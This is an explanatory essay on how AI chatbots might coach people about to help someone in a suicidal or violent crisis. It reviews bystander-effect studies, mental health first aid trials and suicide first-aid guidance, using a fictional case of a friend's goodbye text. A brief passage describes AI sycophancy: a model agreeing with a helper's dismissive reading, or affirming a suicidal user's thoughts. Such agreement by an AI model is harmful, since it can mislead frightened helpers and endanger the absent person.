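# How AI should coach people who are about to help someone else in a crisis

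## When someone asks an AI how to help another person

People ask AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot for advice about other people's emergencies as well as their own. For example, someone might ask what to do after a friend sends a message that reads like a goodbye, or after a colleague rings in tears and then hangs up.

When someone asks an AI how to help a person in crisis, three parties are involved. The helper is the user, who asks for advice and is about to act on the situation. The absent person is the one in crisis, who is not in the conversation and may not know that anyone has asked. The model is the AI system that answers, and in an ordinary chat its only information about the situation is what the helper types.

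"About to act" means that the helper will do something within minutes or hours and wants to know what to say or do. With so little time, the helper will probably use the model's advice more or less unchanged, whereas a woman who wonders how to support her depressed brother through the winter can read other sources, think it over and reject bad advice.

It is hard to say how many people ask an AI how to help someone else. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) classified over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. One in seven of the conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone other than the user. Among conversations on emotional wellbeing, 11.5% were about supporting children, friends or relatives, and emotional questions became more common in the evening and at night. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health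 Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analysed chat histories donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Between 46% and 64% of health conversations concerned the user, and questions about a dependent made up between 1% and 11%, depending on the country and the user's gender.

Neither count separates crises from other health questions. The examples in Microsoft AI's *Health Check* are children's wellbeing, ageing parents' medicines and partners' test results, so people helping in an emergency are probably a small fraction of the one in seven. Data from emergency services give a better idea of how often someone else reports a crisis. *Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2022) cites 2011 data showing that about a quarter of calls to the main US suicide line came from third parties. *Role of the police in linking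 individuals experiencing mental health crises* reports that police in one district of 198,000 people took 492 calls about mental health crises in a year. Only 19% came from the person in crisis, while 34% came from a neighbour or bystander and 15% from family or friends.

### Terms from first aid and suicide prevention

A crisis is a situation in which someone may soon come to serious harm through their own actions, someone else's actions, illness or an accident. This is broader than the usual clinical sense. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a mental health crisis as a moment when distress overwhelms a person's ability to cope, which would leave out a calm man whose partner is about to attack him. A bystander is any stranger, friend or relative who witnesses or learns of an emergency and could act.

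Laypeople can train to help someone in a crisis. Mental health first aid (MHFA) is the help a trained layperson gives someone with a mental health problem until professional help arrives or the crisis passes. The course that teaches it is also called MHFA. In studies of first aid training, the "recipient" is the person a trainee helps. Gatekeeper training is a short course that teaches laypeople to notice suicide risk, ask about it and refer the person to care. One well-known version is QPR ("question, persuade, refer"). Means safety is putting time and distance between a person at risk and the things they could use to harm themselves.

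A crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, is a phone, text or chat service staffed by trained people. Worried friends and relatives can also contact it. *Demographics and Use of an Addiction Helpline for Concerned Significant Others* distinguishes a hotline, which generally offers crisis support around the clock, from a helpline, which gives information and encouragement at fixed hours, but much of the research does not distinguish them clearly. Some crisis centres can also call on a mobile crisis team, which brings mental health workers to the person. A welfare check is a visit by police or other responders to see whether someone is safe, usually at another person's request.

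Imminent risk is a judgement that serious harm is likely within hours or a few days unless someone acts. The 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) defines it by a "close temporal connection" between the person's present state and actions that could lead to suicide. The policy allows staff to make that judgement from a third party's report that the person has stated a desire and an intent to die and can act on them.

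Calibration is the match between how sure someone is and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated adviser is 70% sure, they are right about seven times in ten. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user when the facts do not warrant it. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, worry that a sycophantic model will affirm a suicidal user's dangerous thoughts. When the user is a helper, the model would more likely agree too readily with the helper's reading of the person in crisis, who is not there to object.

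### Neighbouring situations

Much of the work on AI and suicide is about a model talking to the person at risk. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 adults in the United States who had turned to a chatbot during a crisis, often because they could not reach a professional or were afraid of burdening other people. In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that chatbots should treat such users as a gatekeeper would, by asking directly about risk, staying in the conversation, and working with them to find a next step they can manage. When a worried friend asks the model for help instead, the friend is the gatekeeper and the model advises her. Much of the same knowledge applies, such as which questions to ask and how to ask them, but the model cannot question the person at risk directly.

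Software that scans chats for signs of suicide risk has to handle both people at risk and people trying to help them. Anthropic designed its detection system to cover people who want guidance on helping someone else. But it would be a mistake to answer a helper as if she were the one at risk. She may be frightened and need some kindness, but she asked for practical steps she can take.

General mental health information is different because nobody's safety depends on the next half hour, but a helper's question can look just like a request for it. "What do you say to someone who is suicidal?" might come from a student nurse with an essay due or from a man outside his friend's front door. Anthropic's tests of how Claude responds to single messages about suicide and self-harm separate clearly concerning requests, benign ones such as questions about prevention research, and ambiguous ones. A helper's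 one hurried line could fall into the benign group or the ambiguous one. Costa-Gomes and colleagues had a similar problem when they sorted conversations, because their classifier gave the general label to anything unclear. That category made up over 40% of the total. They suspect that personal worries lie behind part of it, and some of it probably comes from helpers too.

A company may also alert someone about a user. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that can notify an adult whom the user has nominated. There, the company makes contact first, because of what the person at risk wrote. When a helper asks a model for advice, by contrast, the model has only the information the helper passes on about the absent person. The first situation can lead to the second. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* explains that the notification encourages the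 contact to check in, and a contact who then asks a chatbot how to do that has become a helper.

### Advice at one remove

Crisis-line counsellors do the closest human equivalent of this work. In a tip sheet quoted by Gould and colleagues, the Lifeline tells them to "coach the third-party caller" on how to talk to the person at risk and help that person connect to more help. Gould and colleagues collected counsellors' reports on 172 such calls at six US crisis centres between December 2016 and October 2018. Every call was about someone the counsellor judged to be at imminent risk.

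The most obvious loss is that the counsellor cannot question the person at risk. The 988 Lifeline requires its staff to ask everyone who makes contact whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. When a friend calls instead, the counsellor can learn only what the friend knows. In 37 of the 172 calls (21.5%), the caller's information came from text messages. Counsellors nearly always learned that the person was thinking of suicide. But their form listed seven other signs of suicidal desire, such as hopelessness and feeling like a burden, and they had no information about each of these in roughly half to three-quarters of calls. The study included only calls that counsellors had already judged urgent, so it cannot show how often a friend's account gave them too little information to make any judgement.

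A counsellor can sometimes reach the person at risk, either directly or through others. The 988 Lifeline suggests a three-way call that includes the person, or using the caller's details to contact them directly. In the 172 calls that Gould and colleagues studied, counsellors contacted the person themselves in only 4, but they contacted a mobile outreach team in 48 and emergency services in 45. A model in an ordinary chat has none of these options. It has to get its information from the helper, who may be guessing, and rely on the helper to take any action.

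The model also cannot see what its advice leads to. This is partly true of people who do this job too. When callers contacted emergency services themselves, the crisis centre knew that responders had set out in only 5 of 57 cases. But a model can find out what happened only if the helper comes back to the chat. Until then, she has to remember the advice, put it into her own words and say it to someone who may respond in a way nobody planned for, and the model can't suggest something else if the conversation goes badly.

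There is some evidence that supporting family and friends can help a person in crisis. Gould and colleagues describe an earlier study in Quebec by Mishara and colleagues, who compared four programmes for the families and friends of suicidal men who were not seeking help. They followed up 131 of the relatives and friends, and the men's suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and depressive symptoms declined under all four programmes. But the study compared the programmes only with one another, so we don't know how many of the men would have improved anyway as the crisis passed. The programmes were also provided by a suicide prevention service, which is very different from a single chat with an AI.

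Finally, the advice can affect the safety of both the helper and the person at risk. The 988 Lifeline asks its staff to confirm that a third party is willing and able to take a step before relying on them to do so. It also supports a caller's wish to stay anonymous where naming them to the person at risk could put either of them in more danger, as with a victim of violence. The two people's interests can conflict, since going over immediately may be best for the person at risk but a bad idea for the helper.

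### Maya and Daniel

In a fictional case, Maya tells a model at 23:40 that her friend Daniel has texted her "thanks for everything, look after the dog" and has stopped answering. He lives 30 minutes away and lost his job last month. He once asked her never to call the police on him.

Two more invented cases differ from Maya's in important ways. In the first, a student's flatmate believes the neighbours are poisoning him. The flatmate is in the next room, and the student wants to know what to say to him.

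In the other, a man hears shouting and the sound of blows through the wall of his flat. He barely knows the couple next door and wonders whether to knock.

Maya has already taken a step by asking, but she may still talk herself out of doing more. What makes people in her position act, and what holds them back? Would Daniel be any better off if she had taken a first aid course? If she gets through to him, should the model give her words to say, and can she use them while frightened? She may sound sure that he is in danger, or sure that he is only being dramatic, and it is unclear how much weight the model should give either judgment.

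The text mentions neither death nor any intention. How much can anyone conclude from it, together with a lost job and a silence of unknown length? Should she call an emergency number now, try a crisis line first, or drive over, which would take half an hour? What might she find when she gets there, and who looks after her? Daniel's request about the police is the only thing in the story that comes from him and bears on what she should do, and he made it before tonight. Should she still honor it, and how much of his private life should she type into a chatbot? The companies that build these models have to decide how a model should respond to a message like hers, and someone has to check whether it does.

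## What makes bystanders act or hold back

In 1970 the American social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley explained why bystanders may not help in an emergency by dividing helping into five steps. A bystander has to notice that something is happening, see it as an emergency, feel responsible for acting, know what to do, and then do it. Someone who gets stuck at any step can look indifferent but still care a great deal. A man who hears shouting through his wall may take it for a television, assume that a closer neighbour will deal with it, or want to help but have no idea how.

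Psychologists usually name three things that hold people back. Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels less obliged to act when others could act too. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when people look around to see whether others are worried, see only straight faces, and all wrongly conclude that nothing is wrong. Evaluation apprehension is the fear of looking foolish, for example by calling an ambulance for someone who turns out to be asleep.

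### The seizure experiment

The best-known evidence comes from *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968). The researchers had in mind the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 neighbours had reportedly watched without calling the police. Those neighbours could see lights in other windows but could not tell what anyone else was doing, and Darley and Latané recreated this in a laboratory.

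Each student sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom about the personal problems of college life with what seemed to be other students but were recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter had promised not to listen. One of the recorded voices, a young man who had mentioned that he was prone to seizures, began to stammer, asked for help, choked and went quiet. The researchers varied how many other people the student believed were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure. They ended the session after six minutes. The main comparison involved 52 women.

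| Other listeners the student believed in | Students | Reported before the voice cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who thought they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, but 38% of those who thought four others could also hear it never did.

The students who stayed in their rooms often asked the experimenter whether the young man was all right, and many had trembling hands and sweating palms. Darley and Latané concluded that these students were still deciding whether to help. Afterwards, 65 students went through a checklist of thoughts they might have had during the seizure. Twenty-six had not known exactly what was happening, 20 had suspected a fake, and 18 had not known what to do. These are problems with the second and fourth steps, seeing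 an emergency and knowing how to respond.

Students in the larger groups also said the other listeners had made no difference to them, although the results show a large difference. People may not notice when they are leaving something to others, so asking them whether they are doing it may not help much.

### Why danger changes the picture

Researchers have since replicated the basic finding many times. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) pooled 105 independent results from the 1960s to 2010, with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of other people reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation (g = -0.35), which psychologists would usually call a small to medium effect.

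The bystander effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous, when an attacker was present, and when the risk of helping was physical. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and with less doubt, and that the alarm they feel pushes them to act. Other bystanders can also be an advantage in a dangerous situation because they can help. The effect was also weaker when the bystanders knew one another, and stronger when the others were actors told to do nothing or were present only virtually.

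Daniel may be in as much danger as anyone in these studies, but Maya has only a polite text and a silence to go on, whereas the man in the flat can hear the blows. People hesitate most in ambiguous situations like hers.

### What street cameras recorded

Researchers cannot ethically stage a real assault, but they can study assaults recorded by city cameras. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of the conflicts, at least one bystander stepped in to calm things down or help a victim. The rate did not differ significantly between the three cities, even though people in Cape Town feel much less safe in public. Each extra bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by about 10%. Philpot and colleagues also note that later research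 has questioned the story that 38 witnesses did nothing during Kitty Genovese's murder.

The researchers counted even a calming open-handed gesture as stepping in. But the footage had no sound, so they must have missed people who intervened only by speaking. Most of the cameras covered city-centre streets with bars and shops, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

The seizure experiment measured how likely a given person is to help, while Philpot and colleagues used the footage to measure how likely it is that at least one bystander helps, so the findings don't conflict. In the filmed conflicts, fewer than four of about 16 bystanders intervened on average, yet the victim nearly always got some help.

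Darley and Latané calculated the chance that a victim gets help from the chance that each bystander acts. If each of *n* bystanders independently has a probability *P* of helping, the probability that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. In their experiment, a student who believed that four others were listening had a 31% chance of reporting the seizure before the victim's voice cut out. With five such people, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.69⁵, or about 16%, so the chance that at least one does is 84%. The chance is 86% for two people at 62% each, and 85% for one person alone. The victim's chances by that point are about the same in all three cases, but help comes later in the larger group. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had acted, while nobody in the largest groups had.

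Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2019), in *Social relations and presence of others predict bystander intervention*, analysed footage of 81 assaults in Copenhagen that had come to police attention. Someone intervened in 85% of them, but each individual was less likely to do so as the number of bystanders grew. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they expected people to feel safer acting in company. Bystanders who knew someone involved in the conflict were more likely to step in, and this mattered more than the size of the crowd. Maya, who is Daniel's friend, may therefore be more likely to act than the man who barely knows the couple next door.

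In 80 filmed street conflicts, Lindegaard, Liebst and colleagues (2022) found that bystanders were 19 times more likely to intervene when there was some danger than when there was none (*Does Danger Level Affect Bystander Intervention in Real-Life Conflicts?*). Whether the danger was low, medium or high made no detectable difference. It seems that people need to see that a situation is dangerous, but do not respond much to how dangerous it is.

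Levine (2025), in *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, concludes from this line of research that getting people to intervene is no longer the main problem in serious emergencies, and that psychologists should study how to make intervention succeed. This is a fair reading of the evidence on street violence, where a dozen people can see the same fight. But if Maya is the only person who received a private message, no one else can step in when she hesitates.

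### Strangers who prevented a suicide

The evidence closest to Maya's situation comes from people who stopped a stranger's suicide. *Intervening to prevent a suicide in a public place* (Owens, Derges and Abraham, 2019) reports interviews with 12 people whom a stranger had stopped from killing themselves and 21 people who had stopped someone else. Thirteen of the interveners were members of the public, and the other eight were staff whose jobs sometimes brought them into contact with suicidal people. The interviewees described 50 incidents in total.

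The suicidal people were hard to notice because they rarely looked upset. They remembered feeling numb and cut off, as if "in a bubble", and several had believed that nobody could see them. Interveners mainly noticed that the person was somewhere odd. The 28 people interviewed for *Experiences of receiving a bystander intervention during a suicide attempt* (Cliffe, Katsampa and colleagues, 2026) also described hiding their feelings and intentions, and they preferred a gentle approach that did not draw more attention to them. So the calm tone of Daniel's text should not reassure Maya much.

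Interveners had to bring the person back into contact with the world around them, move them somewhere safer, and get help. Most began with something simple, like "Are you OK?" They gave their names, asked where the person lived, talked about everyday things or offered a warm drink. Some just sat there. The survivors said the stranger's calm and sincerity mattered at least as much as the words. Several could not have explained why they wanted to die, and some were glad nobody asked.

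Owens and colleagues conclude that people do not need a script and should not worry about saying the wrong thing. They do not claim this holds everywhere, and conversations between friends or over the phone may call for something else. All the interveners they found had succeeded, so we cannot know from the study whether people who failed said much the same things.

Getting help was the hardest part for members of the public. None of them had thought to call the emergency services before approaching, and once they had started talking to the person, they feared that a call would make the person panic and run. One woman looked down to unlock her phone, and the person she was talking to ran off. Staff had usually raised the alarm first and only had to keep the person safe until help came. Other passers-by mostly ignored requests for help, though occasionally someone in the crowd had quietly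 called the emergency services.

Because Maya is at home, she has time before she gets through to Daniel to find someone else who is awake and able to make a second call. Then, if Daniel answers, she can stay on the line with him.

### Can training get people to step in?

Many American universities teach students to intervene when they see signs of a sexual assault, and some of these courses follow steps much like Latané and Darley's. *Effects of bystander programs on the prevention of sexual assault* (Kettrey, Marx and Tanner‐Smith, 2019) reviewed 27 studies of such programmes in schools and universities, 21 of them randomised trials. One to four months after a course, students who had taken it intervened more often than students who had not. By six months the difference was no longer statistically significant.

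The review also looked at each step separately. The courses had little or no effect on noticing an assault, but they made students better at recognising a situation that called for action (g = 0.57 straight afterwards). Students felt no more responsible at first, but felt modestly more responsible one to four months later (g = 0.32, from three studies). They also seemed to know better what to do by then, but that result comes from a single non-randomised study.

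Students intervened more after the courses, but it is unclear whether this was because the courses had moved them through the five steps. In *Effects of bystander sexual assault prevention programs on promoting intervention skills*, Kettrey and Marx (2020) report that behaviour improved more consistently than the skills that were supposed to produce it, and they call for research on whether the skills cause the behaviour. The five steps are useful for finding out where someone is stuck, but these trials do not prove that helping them past that step will make them act.

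The 2019 review found no evidence that students who took the courses committed fewer sexual assaults. *Effects of Campus Sexual Assault Prevention Programs on Attitudes and Behaviors* (Kettrey, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) pooled 80 studies of campus prevention programmes of all kinds and found a small reduction in victimisation (g = 0.15) but no significant effect on perpetration.

Stepping in may still be useful despite these results. A student who takes the course and later walks a drunk friend home may well prevent an assault, but counting the assaults that course members commit would not show that. The trials show that training can change what bystanders do for a few months, but they provide very little evidence about what happens to the people being helped. Research on first aid courses has a similar gap.

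### What is left to do once someone has asked

People who ask a model about a friend have already noticed something and suspect that it matters. That puts them ahead of many of the bystanders in these studies, though they may be only halfway through the second step. Maya, for example, may be asking because she cannot tell whether Daniel's text is a goodbye. People who ask are most likely to lack a sense that it is up to them to act, and some idea of how.

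A model can help most with the second of these. Darley and Latané distinguish between intervening directly, which may be dangerous or require skill or strength, and reporting the emergency to someone who can deal with it. Their students only had to walk down a corridor and tell somebody. The man in the flat may think his only options are to knock on the door, which could get him hurt, or to do nothing. A model can tell him that he could also phone for help.

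The model can also help with embarrassment. The students worried about overreacting and looking foolish, and Maya may feel the same about ringing people near midnight over a text that mentions a dog. The model can point out that if she is wrong, the likely result is an awkward conversation, which Daniel will probably forgive.

The model should be careful with its own tone. Maya is alone, so she may judge how urgent the situation is from the model's reply instead of other bystanders' faces. If the reply opens with three relaxed paragraphs about supporting a friend through a difficult time, she could reasonably conclude that nothing urgent is going on. This would be pluralistic ignorance with only one human involved. Sycophancy would make it worse, for example if she wrote that Daniel was probably just being dramatic and the model agreed.

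### Could asking a model slow people down?

Typing to a chatbot takes time, and it can feel like helping even when no one has yet helped the person in danger. In the seizure experiment, 95% of the students who reported the seizure did so in the first half of the time available, and nobody who had waited more than three minutes reported it. If helpers at home behave similarly, a long chat could use up the minutes when they are most likely to act.

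But the students who never reported had nobody to consult. They stayed in their rooms, upset and undecided, and some said afterwards that they had not known what to do. A clear suggestion might have persuaded a few of them to leave their rooms. The effect of asking a model probably depends on what the person would have done otherwise. Asking delays someone who was about to ring for help by a few minutes, but it may greatly help someone who would have kept hesitating.

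A helper might also feel less responsible because an AI that seems to know more than she does is involved. In one part of the seizure experiment, five women believed the other listener was a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital emergency ward. All five reported the seizure before the voice cut out, after an average of 60 seconds, so the supposed expert did not seem to hold them back. But five people are too few to settle the question, and reporting the seizure took no medical knowledge.

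None of the bystander studies described here gave people an AI to consult, so they cannot show whether consulting one delays action or makes people feel less responsible for helping. A direct test would stage an emergency, give a chatbot to a random half of the participants, and time how long everyone took to get help. Whatever such a test would show, it makes sense for the AI to put the most urgent action in its first sentence, leave any questions until after that, and state plainly that it cannot contact anyone itself, in case the user assumes it can.

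### Maya and Daniel's brother

Suppose Maya adds that she hasn't rung Daniel's brother because he "must already know". Darley and Latané described how bystanders excuse their own inaction with almost the same thought, that "somebody else must be doing something". Like the students in their separate rooms, Maya doesn't know what the other person is doing.

Maya's assumption is weaker than the students'. They had good reason to think the others could hear the seizure, but she doesn't know whether Daniel texted his brother. If he didn't, she may be the only bystander, and if he did, his brother may assume that Maya, who is closer to Daniel, is dealing with it.

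The model would do better to ask her whether she has heard from the brother tonight than whether she is leaving it to someone else, since the students who did that were unaware of it. If she hasn't heard from him, she can ring him now. If he doesn't pick up, she should carry on as though nobody else knows. If he does, the two of them should agree before hanging up who will keep trying to reach Daniel and who will call for help. Otherwise, each may go back to assuming that the other is handling it.

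## Mental health first aid and its effect on the person helped

MHFA courses teach roughly what Maya is trying to do. Betty Kitchener, an educator who had used mental health services, and Tony Jorm, a mental health researcher, created the first one in Australia in 2000. They borrowed the idea from physical first aid. Mental health first aiders do not diagnose or treat anyone, just as knowing how to stop bleeding does not make someone a surgeon. *Receiving support for mental health problems from family and friends* (Morgan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 8 million people in 30 countries have taken a course.

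The standard adult course lasts 12 hours in Australia and eight in the United States. It covers depression, anxiety, psychosis and substance use, as well as crises such as suicidal thoughts, panic attacks and overdoses. Trainees learn a five-part action plan with the acronym ALGEE:

1. Approach the person, and assess and assist with any crisis.
2. Listen and communicate without judging.
3. Give support and information.
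4. Encourage the person to get suitable professional help.
5. Encourage other supports, such as family, friends and self-help.

Listening without judging is hard when the person believes something untrue. The student whose flatmate thinks the neighbours are poisoning him should acknowledge that this must be frightening and let him talk about it, without trying to convince him that it isn't happening.

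### The advice on suicide

*Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviours* (Mental Health First Aid International, 2021) gives the fullest version of the suicide advice. It says that a first aider who even mildly suspects someone is suicidal should approach them, describe what caused the worry, and ask directly, "Are you having thoughts of suicide?" or "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" The exact words matter less than asking directly, but the question should not hint at the answer the helper wants, as in "You're not thinking of doing anything stupid, are you?" Helpers who feel unable to ask should find someone who can.

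If the answer is yes, the first aider should stay calm, thank the person for saying so, and ask open questions about what they are thinking and feeling. The advice is to avoid arguing, debating whether suicide is wrong, using guilt or threats, playing down the person's problems, and cheerful phrases like "everything will be alright". Helpers are also told that genuine care matters more than saying all the right things, which fits what survivors told Owens and colleagues about the strangers who stopped them.

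The first aider then has to find out how urgent the situation is by asking whether the person has a plan, has decided when to carry it out, has taken any steps towards it, has been drinking or using drugs, and has attempted suicide before. People with a specific plan, the means, a set time and an intention to act are at the highest risk, but someone without a plan may still be in danger.

First aiders should not leave a suicidal person alone. They should work with the person on a safety plan that sets out what each of them will do and when, covers a period short enough to manage, and includes numbers to call if the suicidal thoughts get worse. They should encourage the person to get professional help and, if the person refuses, call a crisis line themselves for advice. They should never agree to keep a risk of suicide secret, and one suggested reply is "I care about you too much to keep a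 secret like this."

### How experts chose the advice

*Cross-cultural generalizability of suicide first aid actions* explains that researchers rely on expert consensus because nobody can randomly assign what friends say to someone in a suicidal crisis. The researchers use the Delphi method, in which a panel rates a list of statements, sees a summary of the ratings, and then rates the doubtful ones again.

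For *Re-development of mental health first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour* (2014), Ross, Kelly and Jorm collected advice from 66 websites, five books, four journal articles and the materials of six suicide prevention courses. They turned it into statements and gave them to two panels, one of 41 professionals and one of 35 people who had been suicidal. A statement went into the guidelines if at least 80% of each panel rated it important or essential. If it narrowly missed, the panels rated it again. After three rounds, 164 of 436 statements had passed, compared with 30 in the previous version of the guidelines, from 2008.

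The two panels mostly agreed, but they disagreed about whether first aiders should remind a suicidal person that they are loved and would be missed, which many friends would naturally say. Of the people who had been suicidal, 76% wanted first aiders to do this, but only 33% of the professionals did, so the statement failed. A model therefore has no good reason to stop Maya from telling Daniel she would miss him, but it shouldn't present this as standard advice.

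The method has some weaknesses. Most of the statements came from websites, so the panels were largely judging advice already in circulation and would easily approve a mistake that experts share. All the panellists came from developed English-speaking countries. Although the advice was for helpers, there was no separate panel of people who had cared for someone suicidal, because the researchers had found them hard to recruit for the 2008 version.

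### What trials of the course have measured

Trainees might learn a lot from a course and fully intend to help, but never do so. They might also help more often without leaving the recipient any better off.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of Mental Health First Aid training* (Morgan, Ross and Reavley, 2018) pooled 18 controlled trials with 5,936 participants. The table gives the results as Cohen's *d*, which measures a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

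| Outcome | Straight after the course | Up to 6 months | More than 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of mental health first aid | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Recognising a mental health problem | 0.22* | 0.52 | 0.22* |
| Beliefs about effective treatments | 0.45 | 0.19 | no data |
| Less stigma | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.08* |
| Confidence in helping | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.21* |
| Intention to help | 0.75 | 0.55* | 0.26* |
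| Amount of help given | −0.06* | 0.23 | no data |
| Quality of help given | 0.73* | −0.01* | 0.25* |
| Recipients' mental health | no data | 0.14* | −0.09* |

The course clearly teaches people something, and some of it lasts, although each figure for more than six months comes from only one or two trials. Trainees also become more confident, which could be a risk if their skill doesn't improve as much.

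The evidence is weaker for the outcomes further down the table. Trainees reported giving somewhat more help in the first six months, but nobody checked these reports, and knowing they had taken the course may have influenced their answers. The effect also disappeared in trials that compared the course with other mental health education. Only a few trials measured the quality of the help, which Morgan and colleagues call arguably the key outcome, and the results were too uncertain to show whether it improved.

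Other reviewers looked only at what trainees did after the course and how the people they helped fared. They searched the literature up to March 2021 and found 31 studies, nine of them rigorous enough to test whether the course worked. In three of the nine, trainees used their skills more than the comparison group. In the other six there was no significant change, but four had lost so many participants that they could easily have missed a real change.

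Very few researchers had asked the recipients. In one trial, pupils of trained teachers said they had received more information about mental health, but not more help. In another, teenagers whose parents had taken the course felt no better supported than other teenagers after one, two or three years. The reviewers found no significant improvement in recipients' mental health in any of the nine studies. They also noted that nobody had measured how recipients felt immediately after the help, which is when first aid ought to make the most difference.

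### The Cochrane review and the replies to it

In 2023 Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published *Mental Health First Aid as a tool for improving mental health*, which covers 21 randomised trials with 22,604 participants. The reviewers' main question was whether people's mental health was better six to 12 months after someone in their community had taken the course.

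Only three of the studies, with 3,939 participants, addressed this question, and all had a high risk of bias. The pooled odds ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.28). An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the results are consistent with a worthwhile effect, no effect, or an effect in the wrong direction. The reviewers concluded that the course "may have little to no effect" but that the evidence was very uncertain. They found no published data on harms.

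Rachel Richardson, one of the reviewers, has suggested two possible harms. A first aider could direct someone to a service that is unavailable, or could take on too much and feel responsible for a situation beyond them. A model's advice could lead to both, especially if it gives Maya the number of a line that is closed at midnight.

Morgan, Reavley and Ross (2023), three researchers at the University of Melbourne, answered the review in *Mental health first aid training works*. They point out that several of the trials measured the mental health of everyone in the study, whether or not anyone had given them first aid. This makes a benefit to the people helped hard to detect. Suppose help from a trained teacher improves a pupil's mental health by half a standard deviation, an impressive effect, and one pupil in ten receives it. The average for the whole school then rises by only 0.05 standard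 deviations. Even a simple trial would need about 12,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that, roughly three times as many as the Cochrane review had.

Morgan and colleagues also argue that good trials of physical first aid have not shown health benefits for recipients either, and nobody suggests abolishing it. The comparison is only partly fair, because someone giving physical first aid can often see whether it has worked, as when bleeding stops, while a friend who has just had a difficult conversation about suicide may have no idea whether it helped. Claire Kelly, director of international programmes at Mental Health First Aid Australia (2023), which runs the course, acknowledges that the effects of such a conversation are "deeply personal" and hard to measure in numbers.

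The Melbourne researchers are not neutral, since they wrote the 2018 meta-analysis and their university works with Mental Health First Aid Australia to evaluate its courses. They are right that the Cochrane result does not show the course fails, but it also gives no reason to think the course works. Their title goes further than their argument supports, at least for recipients.

Mental health a year later may not be the right thing to measure. Commenting on an article by Richardson, Curtis Steiger, who had taught the course in the Australian military, compared this to judging CPR by its effect on heart disease, when CPR keeps someone alive until a cardiologist can treat them. Richardson replied that organisations paying for a course should know whether it improves people's mental health. That seems reasonable for a school deciding how to spend its training budget, but for Daniel it matters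 much more whether he is safe until morning and whether somebody then gets him proper care. None of these trials measured either outcome.

Newer research still does not show whether the training benefits the person helped. Tuerxun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of mental health first aid training for nursing students*, followed 49 students in northwestern China without a comparison group and measured only the students. *Mental Health First Aid training for Chile and Argentina* describes a randomised trial with 240 participants who will answer questionnaires until six months after the course. A trial of that size would be unlikely to detect an effect on the people the participants help.

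### Asking the recipients

In December 2022, Morgan, Wright and colleagues surveyed 1,116 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia who had recently had a mental health problem and received support from someone close to them. The helper did not need to have taken a course. The researchers asked what the helper had done and compared it with the MHFA guidelines.

Of the 517 people who had suicidal thoughts, 47% said their helper had asked about those thoughts, 44% said the helper had told them how much their death would hurt their family and friends, and 30% said the helper had tried to make them see that suicide is wrong. Of the 124 who had been at immediate risk, 40% said the helper had asked whether they had a plan, and 67% said the helper had made sure they were not alone.

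People whose helpers had done more of the recommended things were more likely to say that the support had improved their mental health (r = 0.37) and brought them closer to the helper (r = 0.39). Among people who had seen a mental health professional, those whose helpers had done more were also more likely to credit the helper with getting them there (r = 0.49). These correlations are medium to large, but they may not be causal. Someone who has recovered may remember a friend's efforts more kindly, and a thoughtful friend probably also helps in many ways that the questionnaire did not cover. The survey also left out anyone who had received no support and could not include anyone who had died.

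One result went against the guidelines. People whose helpers had said that suicide would hurt their family, or that it is wrong, reported slightly better effects on their mental health and on the relationship than people whose helpers had not. The researchers suggest that even a clumsy conversation about suicide may be better than none. The correlations were weak (0.11 to 0.12) and do not show that guilt is a good tactic. But if Maya tells the model that she has already texted Daniel "think what this would do to your mum", the model should not make her feel that she has done something terrible, and it can suggest what to say next.

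### Does asking about suicide put the idea in someone's head?

Many people, including doctors, are afraid to ask someone about suicide. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey in which a third of 103 general practitioners in England thought that asking could prompt thoughts of self-harm.

Dazzi and colleagues found 13 papers, published between 2001 and 2013, that tested whether asking people about suicide increases suicidal thoughts. None reported a statistically significant rise. Some participants were at high risk. In one study, researchers regularly assessed 63 women with borderline personality disorder and a history of suicide attempts. The women rated themselves as more suicidal after the session than before it in 16.4% of sessions, and less suicidal in 17.5%.

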